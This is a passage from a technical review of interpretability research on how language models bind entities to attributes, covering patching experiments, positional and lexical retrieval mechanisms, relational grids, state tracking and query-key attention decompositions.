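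The reply's objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. The direction in the MLP changed only about 4% of the answers, which Wu and colleagues would count as finding nothing. The other measure, how much of the model's preference for the right name is removed, can mislead when the model is nearly undecided. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, its advantage has halved but the answer hasn't changed. Makelov and colleagues had argued in advance that several components often share one job, so a direction that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone.

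Wu and colleagues also criticised a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which fitted a direction to a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Such a direction may only produce one particular answer, so it should have to work on facts that weren't used to find it. The two groups' results agree on the main practical question, however. When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, exchanging one direction changed 70% of the answers when done in the residual stream and 4% when done in the MLP.

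The experiments on binding are fairly well protected against this problem. They changed vectors in the residual stream, and many exchanged whole vectors, which leaves no direction to choose. Feng and Steinhardt, as well as Dai and colleagues, used particular directions in some experiments, but they took these from averages or from the main variation in the vectors, without searching for directions that changed the answer. Prakash and colleagues searched for subspaces that produced the predicted answer, but they got similar results with whole vectors.

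### How flexible the matching may be

Patching can also mislead if the experimenter has too much freedom in matching an algorithm to a network. Testing an algorithm requires an alignment map, which translates the network's vectors into the algorithm's variables. The experimenter translates two vectors, swaps one variable between them, translates the result back and runs the rest of the network. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

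Most researchers use linear maps, but the theory behind the test allows any reversible map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if the map is unrestricted, any network can match any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, different inputs must produce different vectors, and the vectors must be able to produce every possible output. Intuitively, a powerful enough map can recover the input from the vector and calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After the exchange, it can produce a vector that makes the network give the required answer, so the experimenter attributes to the network a computation that the map performed.

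In practice too, the test with nonlinear maps gave a score of 100% on the Mary and John task for untrained language models with random weights. It also matched the algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. The complexity of the map is therefore informative even when the score isn't, but there is no agreed way to weigh complexity against the score.

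If only linear maps are allowed, success is no longer guaranteed in general, so a high score is informative again. But the test then depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly. A linear map may miss a relation that the model encodes nonlinearly, so a low score doesn't prove that the relation is absent. Running the same test on an untrained network is still a useful check.

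The main edits in the binding experiments meet the linear restriction. Exchanging a whole vector involves no fitted map, and adding an average difference is about as simple as an edit can be. Prakash and colleagues also predicted "beer" when the two stories' own answers were "coffee" and "tea", so copying either answer couldn't have produced the predicted result. Such tests make an accidental match unlikely, but with only two entity groups they can't distinguish some similar codes. For example, a mark for "second" and a mark for "last" lead to the same answers until the text mentions a third group.

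## Interventions on texts with many links and several relations

A mark for order of mention, such as "second", is enough to tell two or three groups of entities apart, but an ordinary text can link dozens of people, places and objects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested lists of up to 20 groups. In the middle of the longest lists, order of mention accounted for only about a fifth of the models' answers.

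### Three ways to retrieve an answer

They compared three mechanisms, which differ in what the model carries to the end of the question:

- The positional mechanism carries the place of the relevant group in the list, such as "second". This is the order mark from the experiments on short texts.
- The lexical mechanism carries the word in the question. For "What does Ann love?" it carries "Ann" and looks for the food that the text links to that name.
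- The reflexive mechanism carries a pointer to the answer, which the model has already picked up from another token.

With an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts that make them lead to different answers. The original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The counterfactual text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves. They saved the vector at the last token of the counterfactual prompt and patched it into the run on the original prompt.

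| What the patched vector carries | Answer from the original text |
|---|---|
| "The second group" | jam |
| "Ann" | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| Nothing that the model uses | tea |

The causal mask makes something like the reflexive mechanism necessary, even though the mechanism seems roundabout. The lexical mechanism can answer what Ann loves because "ale" comes after "Ann", so the vector at "ale" can contain the name. It can't answer who loves ale, because "Ann" comes first and the vector there can't contain anything about ale. Instead, while reading the text, the model copies a pointer to "Ann" into the vector at "ale". When "ale" appears in the question, the model matches it to the earlier "ale" and retrieves the pointer, which it uses at the last token to find "Ann".

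In the table, "pie" is also the answer to the counterfactual question, so the patch might have copied the finished answer. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used counterfactual answers that didn't appear in the original text, such as "cod". A patch that copied the answer would still make the model output "cod", but a copied pointer to "cod" would have nothing in the original text to point to. Gemma-2-2B didn't give the missing word when they patched the last layer before retrieval, but it did when they patched the next layer. The model can therefore name an absent item once it has retrieved the word.

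They also blocked attention between chosen tokens. For questions that need the reflexive route, blocking attention from the question word to its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence, in layers 8 to 12, reduced accuracy to 6%. For questions that can use the lexical route, accuracy was still 90% after they blocked attention from the question word to all the linked items in every layer. The account predicts both results, because only the reflexive route has to retrieve something from the text before the search for the answer begins.

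### What happens with twenty groups

The experiments covered nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks, and two of the models on all ten tasks. Most tasks had three items per group, as in "John performed rock music on the piano".

For the first and last groups in a list of 20, the patched position almost completely determined the answer. For groups in the middle of the list, the positional mechanism predicted the answer only about 20% of the time. Many of the other answers came from groups near the patched position, so the mechanism still located the group approximately. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more precise. The lexical mechanism had the most influence when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when it was the first. Both contributed when the answer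 was in the middle of its group.

As Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the list from 3 to 20 groups, the positional mechanism became steadily less effective for the middle groups. This may be because the vectors of the middle groups overlapped, while a probe could easily identify the first and last groups from theirs. Studies with two or three groups could hardly have found this decline, since such lists have at most one middle group.

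To describe how the mechanisms combine, they gave each group $i$ a score:

$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}.$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the three mechanisms select. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each add a fixed amount to only one group. With 20 groups, the formula has 44 adjustable numbers.

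They fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's answers in the music task. For each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, they averaged the model's probabilities over 150 patching experiments. They used 70% of the combinations for fitting and held out the rest to choose and test the fit. They measured agreement as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from zero to one.

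| Description of the model | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with an exact position instead of a bell curve | 0.85 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |

An exact position did worse than equal probabilities because it confidently predicted one group and was often wrong. The effect of removing either of the other two terms depended on the answer's place in its group. When the answer was the last item, removing the lexical term reduced agreement from 0.94 to 0.75. When it was the first, removing the lexical term made almost no difference, but removing the reflexive term reduced agreement from 0.95 to 0.69.

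The 95% measures how well the formula reproduces averages, and only for probabilities spread over the 20 possible answers. It is not the share of individual answers that the formula gets right. Still, the formula is short and predicts the result of new combinations, which makes it one of the more understandable descriptions of binding so far.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested longer texts by putting filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. In Gemma-2-2B, the pattern was much the same when the text was ten times longer. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism was weaker, and positional information had almost vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest this could explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long documents. Varying the wording of the clauses made no difference,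 but the filler contained no competing people or objects, so real documents would be harder.

### How the architecture changes the mixture

All nine of those models apply rotary position embeddings in the same way in every layer. Many newer designs are hybrids, which use different rotary settings in different layers or leave position encoding out of some layers. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the patching test on 22 models, including nine hybrids. Two of the hybrids had layers without any position encoding.

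The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in all 13 conventional models, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism was the most common in each of the nine hybrids. Among answers that one of the three mechanisms explains, the positional mechanism accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma 4. The two groups nearly overlapped, with 37% for the least positional conventional model and 35% for the most positional hybrid.

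These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three 665-million-parameter models trained the same way. Restricting half the layers to nearby tokens didn't reduce the use of position. Removing position encoding from the other layers as well cut the share of positional answers from 17.6% to 10.0%. The accuracy of a linear probe for an item's place in the list fell from 95% to 83%, while that of a probe for the object linked to the item stayed at 99%.

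The change in mechanism affects accuracy. When a text contained four keys that shared two of their four words, and the model had to find the value of one key, the conventional model was right 85% of the time and the hybrid 57%. When the task was to return every value stored under one key, the hybrid scored 81% and the conventional model 35%. These results fit a model that searches by content, which should be good at collecting everything relevant and poor at telling near-duplicates apart. But they come from small models, and the mixture of mechanisms in larger ones may also depend on training data.

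### A grid for several relations

Each person in the pie example has one favourite food. In a real text, a person also has a birthplace, a home and a job, and the model has to keep these apart. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts in which three entities each have four relations. One text begins with Sean, who comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, and then describes Jose, who was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. The cities can be placed in a table with a row for each person and a column for each relation, so Berlin, where Jose lives, is in row two, column two.

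They looked for this table in the vectors of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They recorded the layer 15 vector at each city's token and used partial least squares regression to predict the city's row and column numbers from it. This method finds the few directions in which the vectors vary most closely with the numbers. Two to five directions gave a nearly perfect fit, and they used shuffled numbers as a baseline. Plotted along the top two directions, the cities form a rough grid, with people differing along one direction and relations along the other.

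Simple roles failed in the mathematical proposals because a role such as "home" doesn't distinguish Sean's home from Jose's. A mark for the person together with a mark for the relation does distinguish them. Because the two marks lie along separate directions, the model doesn't need a new feature for every pair of person and relation.

A regression can find a grid that the model does not use, so Dai and colleagues moved the vector at "Berlin" to 10,000 points across the plane of the grid and recorded the model's score for "Berlin" as the answer. The score was highest inside Berlin's own cell and fell smoothly outside it.

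A second experiment changed which cell the model looked up. The question was "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?", which never names the relation, so the model has to take the column from "Perm" and the row from "Jose". Shifting the vector at "Perm" in the question by one column should make the model answer with the fact about Jose in the next column. In all five subject areas, the shift raised the score of that answer and lowered the score of the original one. Shifting the row at "Jose", or either the row or the column at the last token, also worked.

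As a control, they pushed the vectors along random directions. This barely changed accuracy, while pushing them along the grid's directions reduced it sharply, so it isn't true that any similar push would have the same effect. The test is fairly easy to pass, because a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions usually has little to do with the task. The experiments that move an answer in a predicted direction are stronger evidence.

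Dai and colleagues ran two tests of whether the columns record what a relation means or only when it was mentioned. In the first, they wrote texts in which some of the four relations had similar meanings. For example, Bob "works as" a coach and "serves as" an editor, but "hates being" a guard and "dislikes being" a student. In the grid, the first two jobs were close together, and so were the last two. When three of the relations had similar meanings, those three were close together. Counting alone would not produce this pattern, although the tone of the sentences may explain some of it, since hating and disliking are both negative.

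The second test kept the first person's facts in the usual order and shuffled everyone else's. A regression fitted on the shuffled texts still predicted the original column numbers in unshuffled ones, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8. So if the first person's birthplace comes before their home, a later person's birthplace still goes in the first column, even when it comes second in its own sentence. To do this, the model must detect that two clauses express the same relation. The columns seem to follow the order in which the text introduces relations, with similar relations placed closer together.

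The grid's position varies with the subject of the text. A regression fitted on texts about cities did worse on other subjects until the researchers added a correction to the vectors. They interpret this as one structure that shifts between contexts. But some improvement is almost guaranteed, because their formula calculates a separate correction for each cell from the row and column numbers that the regression then has to predict.

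In one test, a text states that a nurse lives in Singapore, a CEO lives in Canada, the person in Singapore is male and the person in Canada is female. The grid identified the right person from the vector at "female" 94% of the time when the facts went against stereotype and 95% of the time when they agreed with it. Someone could use such a reading to check which relations a model has encoded before it answers.

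The experiments do not show how the model builds the grid. GPT-4o-mini wrote the narratives, and in a set of real documents the researchers could detect the grid only where the text resembled their own examples. The largest grid had only three rows, and the cells of a much larger one would probably overlap, since positional information blurs in lists of 20.

*Slot Machines* (2026) reports that the vector at a single token represents both the current entity and the previous one. The models it tested could use the information about the previous entity for only some purposes, which is another case where a probe can read information that is of limited use to the model.

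### Links that change during a text

When a text describes an object being moved from one box to another, the model could update its record immediately, or leave the record unchanged and work out the answer when asked. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested which of these happens, using seven boxes and instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2".

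Probes trained on the last token's vector in CodeLlama-13B could tell whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, against about 50% for chance. Probes for where every object was stayed below 30%, against about 12% for chance. A full record could still be spread over many tokens, but probes also failed to recover the updated contents of the affected boxes at the instructions. Earlier layers didn't contain the box's earlier contents either, which they would if the model applied the instructions one by one. The model seems to gather the relevant statements once the text specifies which box is in question.

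The model adds an object largely by the same method it uses for the initial description. The two operations use mostly different attention heads in the early steps, but both pass order information through the same subspace.

Removal works less well. A probe could detect a "removed" tag both at the object and at the box number in "Remove the jar from Box 2". Erasing the tag at "jar" made the model list the jar again, but erasing it at the box number had no effect. So the tag that matters marks the jar as gone, without recording which box it left. In the standard test every object appears only once, so this shortcut gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues predicted where it would fail:

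| Instruction and question | Object wrongly left out: CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1, then put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The first instruction is odd because it removes something that isn't there, and a person might hesitate too. The second case has a clear answer, which both models often missed. Erasing the tag brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures in these two cases. In the third case, Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever failed, so it must somehow take the order of events into account. The description of the mechanism predicted these errors before anyone had noticed them, and few such descriptions have passed a test this demanding.

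When a text describes a swap, a model can likewise update its record immediately or work out the result later. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then swaps the contents of R and S and asks what R contains. If the model updated its record at the swap, information about the sock should pass through the swap sentence. Patching in Gemma-2-9B showed that only information about the boxes passed through that sentence, while the word "sock" came directly from its first mention, in the later layers.

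Oh and Demberg conclude that the model keeps the original binding IDs and changes which one it looks up. If the boxes are numbered 1 to 3, the swap acts as a rule that changes 1 to 2 and 2 to 1. For a question about Box R, the model starts with 1, applies the rule to get 2, and retrieves the object marked 2. They call this retrieval-conditioned rebinding.

With all but 38 of its 672 attention heads set to their average output, the model still answered 89% of the questions correctly. With 38 random heads kept instead, it scored 34%, about the rate for guessing among three objects. One group of heads seems to determine where the model attends. When the researchers gave these heads the attention pattern from a text that required the first object, the score for "rabbit" rose by 6.79. In a control, the second text had different objects but the same arrangement, and the score for its own object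 rose by only 0.26, so the heads pass on a location rather than the object itself.

The last step, in which a mark in the query is matched to a mark in the key, is less certain. In Gemma-2-9B, changing the mark in the query redirected the heads' main attention to the other group in 47% of cases. Changing both marks reduced this to 12%, as expected if attention depends only on whether the marks match. In Gemma-3-12B, changing the query redirected attention in 4% of cases, compared with 8% for a random direction. In two Llama models, changing the keys had most of the effect, and changing both sides didn't restore the original pattern. All four models seem to make the swap only at the question, but the evidence for matching marks is good only in Gemma-2-9B.

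### Reality, paintings and beliefs

A text can also give one object two values for the same property at once. A cup may be blue in reality and green in a painting, and a model that kept only the latest colour would confuse the two. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts mental spaces, and proposed that people handle paintings, beliefs, memories and hypothetical cases with the same operation. Formal semantics treats them separately because they follow different logical rules.

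In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for a common mechanism in three models of about three billion parameters. A typical text stated both colours of the cup and then mentioned the cup once more. Probes on that last mention in Qwen2.5-3B could read the real colour with 96% accuracy and the painted one with 94%, compared with 25% for guessing.

They propose that the model uses a value slot, which holds a colour whichever context it belongs to, and a router, which selects the context that a question is about. To find the router's directions, they used distributed alignment search, as Makelov and colleagues had in GPT-2. In Qwen2.5-3B, exchanging four of these directions switched the answer to the painted colour every time. Using an average difference between the two contexts, the kind of edit that worked for binding IDs, switched the answer 58% of the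 time, the same rate as a random direction.

The main experiment tested whether a router learned in one context works in others. Steele and colleagues learned eight directions on one type of context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be green", and used them unchanged on beliefs, the past, possibilities and paintings. In Qwen2.5-3B, this switched 81% to 85% of the answers. On a scale where zero is a random set of directions and one is a router learned on the context being tested, the three models averaged 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71. All three passed the 0.7 threshold set in advance for a shared mechanism, but two passed only narrowly. Directions learned on paintings transferred worst.

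A search for directions that change the answer may find directions that encode the answer itself. This is a concern in Qwen2.5-3B because the edit was at layer 34 of 36, after the heads that contribute most to writing the colours into the output. To check, the researchers took the router from a painting text with a different colour. The model still mostly gave the colour of the painting in its own text, as it should if the edit carries a router, and gave the other colour at most 13% of the time. They describe this check only for paintings, so the evidence for a single router across all the contexts is weaker.

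Studies of belief support the division into slot and router. A companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), separates the slot that holds a value from the router that selects between what a character believes and what is true. Directions for the value worked almost equally well for belief and reality, but directions for selecting one had little effect when applied to the other. Steele and colleagues found the same division in nested contexts. For "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", the model used the same slot as for Alice's present belief but a different router.

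In another test, the text included a rule for who receives a cup of each colour. Edits along one set of directions always changed the colour that Qwen2.5-3B reported and never changed the person it named. Edits along a second set always changed the person, and changed the reported colour 32% of the time. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where the first set also changed the person in 49% of cases. So an edit can change what a model reports about an object without changing what the model infers from that property.

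### How many links a model can hold

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured when models lose track. Each prompt lists $K$ pairs of an entity and a task, sometimes followed by filler, and asks for the task of one entity. Their main measure, $K_{50}$, is the number of pairs at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its level with one pair to chance. For 11 models with up to three billion parameters, it grew with the number of parameters $N$:

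$$K_{50}=c\,N^{0.82}.$$

By this formula, doubling a model's size increases its capacity by a factor of about 1.8. The fit explains 73% of the variation, but the exponent is very uncertain and could be anywhere between 0.67 and 1.25. The models come from only four families.

A broader survey of 30 models, which used a coarser measure, got different results. In the Pythia family, the threshold was 3, 4, 6, 4 and 4 pairs as size increased from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, a range over which the formula predicts a sixteenfold increase. In the Qwen2.5 family, the threshold rose from 3 to 10, then to at least 24, and then fell to 16. The median threshold was 3 for models with training methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. Training evidently matters as well as size, although the survey can't isolate which part of training is responsible. Among the smaller models, Ravulapalli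 and Chadha found no clear effect of training method once they allowed for size, but only three of those models were recent.

Unrelated filler also lowers accuracy. With eight pairs and 256 tokens of filler, every model tested scored between 10% and 31%, including some that had scored over 70% without filler. Filler reduced accuracy even with only one pair to remember, so part of this loss does not depend on the number of pairs. A task that needs several links is harder than these scores suggest. A model that recalls each of ten links 95% of the time may recall all ten as rarely as half the time, depending on whether the errors coincide.

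They also trained small transformers, with 1.3 to 5 million parameters, on the task itself. In two separate implementations, the typical number of training steps before a model learned to recall $K$ pairs was about

$$766\,K^{2.58}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 667\,K^{2.12}.$$

Doubling the number of pairs therefore took four to six times as many steps. These figures leave out the runs that never succeeded. Only two runs succeeded at the largest value of $K$ used for the second exponent, and the exponent falls to 1.7 without that value. The figures are for learning from scratch, so they don't show how much extra training would raise the capacity of an existing language model.

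Across 29 models, those with higher capacity tended to spread the entities' vectors over more dimensions, with a correlation of 0.64. Superposition could explain this, since crowded vectors interfere with each other. But Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that their geometric comparisons don't establish a mechanism. The models belong to only ten families, so they are not independent cases. The vectors also come from the entity's name, which precedes its task in the prompt, so they can't contain the link being tested.

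In all seven models tested, the entity's place in the list helped predict which individual questions the model would get wrong. Predictions based on place scored between 0.59 and 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the overlap between vectors raised the score by at most 0.005. This favours a positional explanation of the errors, as in the lists of 20 groups, although here accuracy was highest at the start of the list and didn't recover at the end.

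Accuracy alone can't even show whether a forgotten link is missing from the vectors. Suppose a model retains a link with probability $s$, finds a retained link with probability $a$, and otherwise guesses, with a chance $b$ of being right. Its accuracy is

$$p=b+(1-b)\,s\,a.$$

A model that loses a fifth of the links and retrieves the rest gets the same score as one that keeps every link but fails to retrieve a fifth of them. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to swap one entity's mark or value inside the model and predict which answer will change.

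## Evidence from attention weights

A model has to attend from one item to another to use a link between them. Each attention score compares two token vectors directly, so a relation that exists only in how two vectors match should show up in the scores. Anyone with access to a model's internals can record where its heads attend, but it is harder to explain why a head attends to one token rather than another.

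### The score as a sum of feature pairs

An attention score is a product of two vectors, and each vector is roughly a sum of features. If $x_i=\sum_m a_m u_m$ at the query position and $x_j=\sum_n b_n w_n$ at the key position, multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij}=\sum_m\sum_n a_m b_n\,G_{mn},\qquad G_{mn}=\frac{u_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,w_n}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

Each term belongs to one query feature and one key feature, and Kamath and colleagues call it a query-key attribution. The full sum also includes terms for biases and for whatever the feature dictionary fails to reconstruct. Fifty active features at each position would produce 2,500 attributions, so the researchers sort them by size and read the largest.

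Here is an example with invented numbers. At the end of "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", suppose the query contains "a name comes next" at strength 2 and "second group" at strength 1. The keys can contain "name" and "second group", each at strength 1. The head's weights give these values of $G$:

| Query feature | Key feature: "name" | Key feature: "second group" |
|---|---|---|
| "A name comes next" | 1.5 | 0 |
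| "Second group" | 0.5 | 2 |

The vector at "Ann" contains both key features, so its score is

$$2\cdot1.5+2\cdot0+1\cdot0.5+1\cdot2=5.5 .$$

"Pete" is a name in the first group and scores 3.5. The first "pie" is not a name and scores 2. If these are the only candidates, the softmax gives "Ann" about 86% of the attention and "Pete" about 12%.

The "second group" term can explain why the head attends more to Ann than to Pete. The 3 from matching a name is the largest term in Ann's score, but it can't explain the difference because Pete's score contains the same 3.

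The attention Ann receives also depends on how her score compares with the other tokens' scores. Adding ten to all three scores would leave the weights unchanged. If another token scored 7, Ann's share would fall to about 18%, even with the same vector for Ann and the same query. For this reason, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) measures a component's influence on a head by how much the component spreads the scores apart across positions. Kamath and colleagues can list the terms for every competing token, including negative terms, but they can't automatically find the competitors that matter.

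The scores also don't show what the head copies. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much each head contributes to the effect of a feature at one position on a feature at another:

$$a_s a_t\,\big(v_t^\top W_O W_V\,v_s\big)\,A_{ts} .$$

Here $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the source and target feature vectors, $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their strengths, and $A_{ts}$ is the attention weight. The method uses a sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream at every layer, so each step passes through only one layer of heads. Without these intermediate features, the number of paths through heads would grow exponentially with the number of layers. However, the steps through MLPs are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt studied.

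### Aunt Sally and multiple choice

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one prompt, the narrator recalls loving visits to Aunt Sally, and the next sentence stops after "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". With an earlier version of their method, they could trace the name to the first "Sally" but couldn't explain why the model attended there, because the method treated the attention pattern as fixed.

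The new analysis found two steps. At the first mention, some heads attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" because "first name" features in the query match features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key. These heads copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally", so the vector at "Sally" records that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally". Their scores come partly from a match with any name and partly from a match with names of aunts and uncles.

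To test this, they weakened the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the keys of the heads that carried the name forward, about 3% to 10% of all heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. They suspect that the edit has to cover so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect.

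A head can make several comparisons at once. When the aunt is called Mary Sue and the second sentence stops after "Mary", the query feature for "Mary" matches a key feature for the token after "Mary". Features for the names of aunts and uncles also match each other. The cross terms between these two matches are weak, so the comparison needs at least two dimensions. Kamath and colleagues call even this account a dramatic oversimplification, and it leaves out the effect of position.

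They also gave the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The relevant heads matched "correct answer" features at the tokens of option B. These heads seem to attend to correct answers in general, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening the features at B and adding them at A or C changed the model's answer. How the model recognises the correct answer is less clear, because much of that computation was in the part that the autoencoders didn't reconstruct.

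### Concordance and discordance heads

When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model answers "Yes", and when asked whether it is red, the model answers "No". Surprisingly, Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by recalling the colour of a banana and then comparing it with the colour in the question.

In both versions, the answer depended on fairly general features at "banana", and the small differences between these features didn't explain the two answers. The versions differed in which heads carried the information. One set, called concordance heads, attended from "yellow" to "banana", and another, called discordance heads, attended from "red" to "banana". The feature pair banana and yellow raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while banana and red did the reverse. The concordance heads then wrote a feature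 for plausible properties, and the discordance heads wrote one for statements that don't fit. If this is right, the link between bananas and yellow lies in the query-key weights of these heads.

Kamath and colleagues intervened on the yellow question by changing only the queries of these heads, adding one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head could also change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" with concordance heads took a stronger edit than changing "Yes" to "No" with discordance heads. They suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, whereas one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

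The same heads responded to arithmetic. When asked whether 18 + 5 = 23, the model matched a feature at "5" with a feature at "23" for numbers that go up in fives. Replacing 5 with 6 reversed the signs of these terms. The model could therefore check the sum without first working it out. These results come from a few hand-picked prompts, and it isn't known how many kinds of statement the heads can check.

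### Finding the compared directions without a dictionary

Query-key attributions are only as good as the features that go into them. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid the need for a feature dictionary. They choose a property, such as order of mention, and collect many queries $q$. For each one they find a key $k^+$ that matches the query in that property and a key $k^-$ that doesn't, keeping other properties the same. They then calculate

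$$\Delta C=\mathbb E\big[q\,(k^+)^\top\big]-\mathbb E\big[q\,(k^-)^\top\big].$$

Each expectation is a table in which each entry is the average product of one query coordinate and one key coordinate. Subtracting one table from the other cancels whatever both kinds of key share and leaves only the part of the interaction that depends on the chosen property.

A singular value decomposition then writes $\Delta C$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ are directions in the queries, the columns of $V$ are the matching directions in the keys, and the numbers in $\Sigma$ measure the strength of each pair. Lee and colleagues count the directions needed to capture 99% of the squared size of $\Delta C$. This count is the number of dimensions the head uses for the property.

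They first tested the method on a single attention head trained on an artificial task. The head received 16 vectors, each encoding two hidden variables and one of ten labels. Another vector had the same values for both variables as one of the 16, but encoded them differently, and the head had to find the match and return its label. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for both variables as long as the head had enough dimensions to hold them separately. When one variable consisted of three yes-or-no values, the keys and queries formed the eight corners of a cube, with matching corners lined up.

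To check that the head used these directions, they swapped two keys' components along them. In their main example, swapping both variables moved all the attention from the correct item to the incorrect one they had chosen. Swapping components along random directions had a much smaller effect.

The method has limits even in this simple setting. When the two variables together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head compressed them into superposition, and the method failed to recover the correct numbers. The head split each variable into independent parts when it had plenty of spare dimensions. Lee and colleagues point out that a person decides what counts as a property, so the result may not match the units the model uses.

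They then applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Some heads in these models pick out the items in a list that belong to a category in the question. For fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries, each category took up just one dimension. Swapping the five-dimensional parts of a fruit's key and an animal's key moved some, but not all, of the attention from one to the other.

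To study binding, Lee and colleagues used prompts that placed nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held one of them. To isolate order, they always asked about the same object but changed its place in the list. To isolate word identity, they made a copy of each prompt that kept the object's place in the list but replaced the object itself, for example jam with a pen, in both the list and the question. Order usually took two or three dimensions, and word identity nine or ten. Exchanging either part moved some attention to another box, and exchanging both moved most of it. Two of the retrieval mechanisms found by patching are therefore located in specific directions of specific heads. The exchanges measured only attention, so they don't show how often the model's answer changed.

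Because the score is linear in the query, researchers can also split it into a part for order, a part for word identity and a remainder. In a published example, the order part favoured one wrong box and the word-identity part favoured another. The final attention weights might not have shown these mistakes. The remainder was not zero, so the head also used information other than order and word identity. To find that information with this method, a researcher would first have to guess what it is.

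### Tracing signals between heads

The feature that a head matches often comes from an earlier head, as it did at "Sally". Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, looked for such connections in GPT-2 Small by decomposing each head's query-key matrix:

$$W_Q^\top W_K=\sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top .$$

Each score becomes a sum of 64 terms, $\sigma_k(x_i\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j)$. Franco and Crovella discarded as many terms as they could while keeping the discarded terms' total at or below zero. When a head attended strongly to one token, usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. A head that attends to the previous token mainly used one term, while a head that detects repeated words used many, as one would expect if it has to compare whole words.

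They then looked for earlier heads that write into these few directions. On the Mary and John task, removing the signal along a connection almost always made the model worse, and strengthening it made the model better. These edits were tiny, with a cosine similarity between the original and edited vectors generally above 0.999.

The approach assumes that a head's singular vectors line up with the features it compares. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examines this assumption with a head trained to attend when particular pairs of features are present. The match can't be perfect in general, because singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other and features in superposition are not. Franco and Crovella expect a feature will often need a few singular vectors rather than one.

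Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* by accounting for the competition between tokens. Their version, ACC++, considers every combination of an earlier component and a singular direction. It removes the most influential combinations one at a time, recalculating the softmax after each removal, until the head would no longer attend to the token. For the Mary and John task in Gemma-2-2B, this reduced the average circuit from 7,086 connections to 215.

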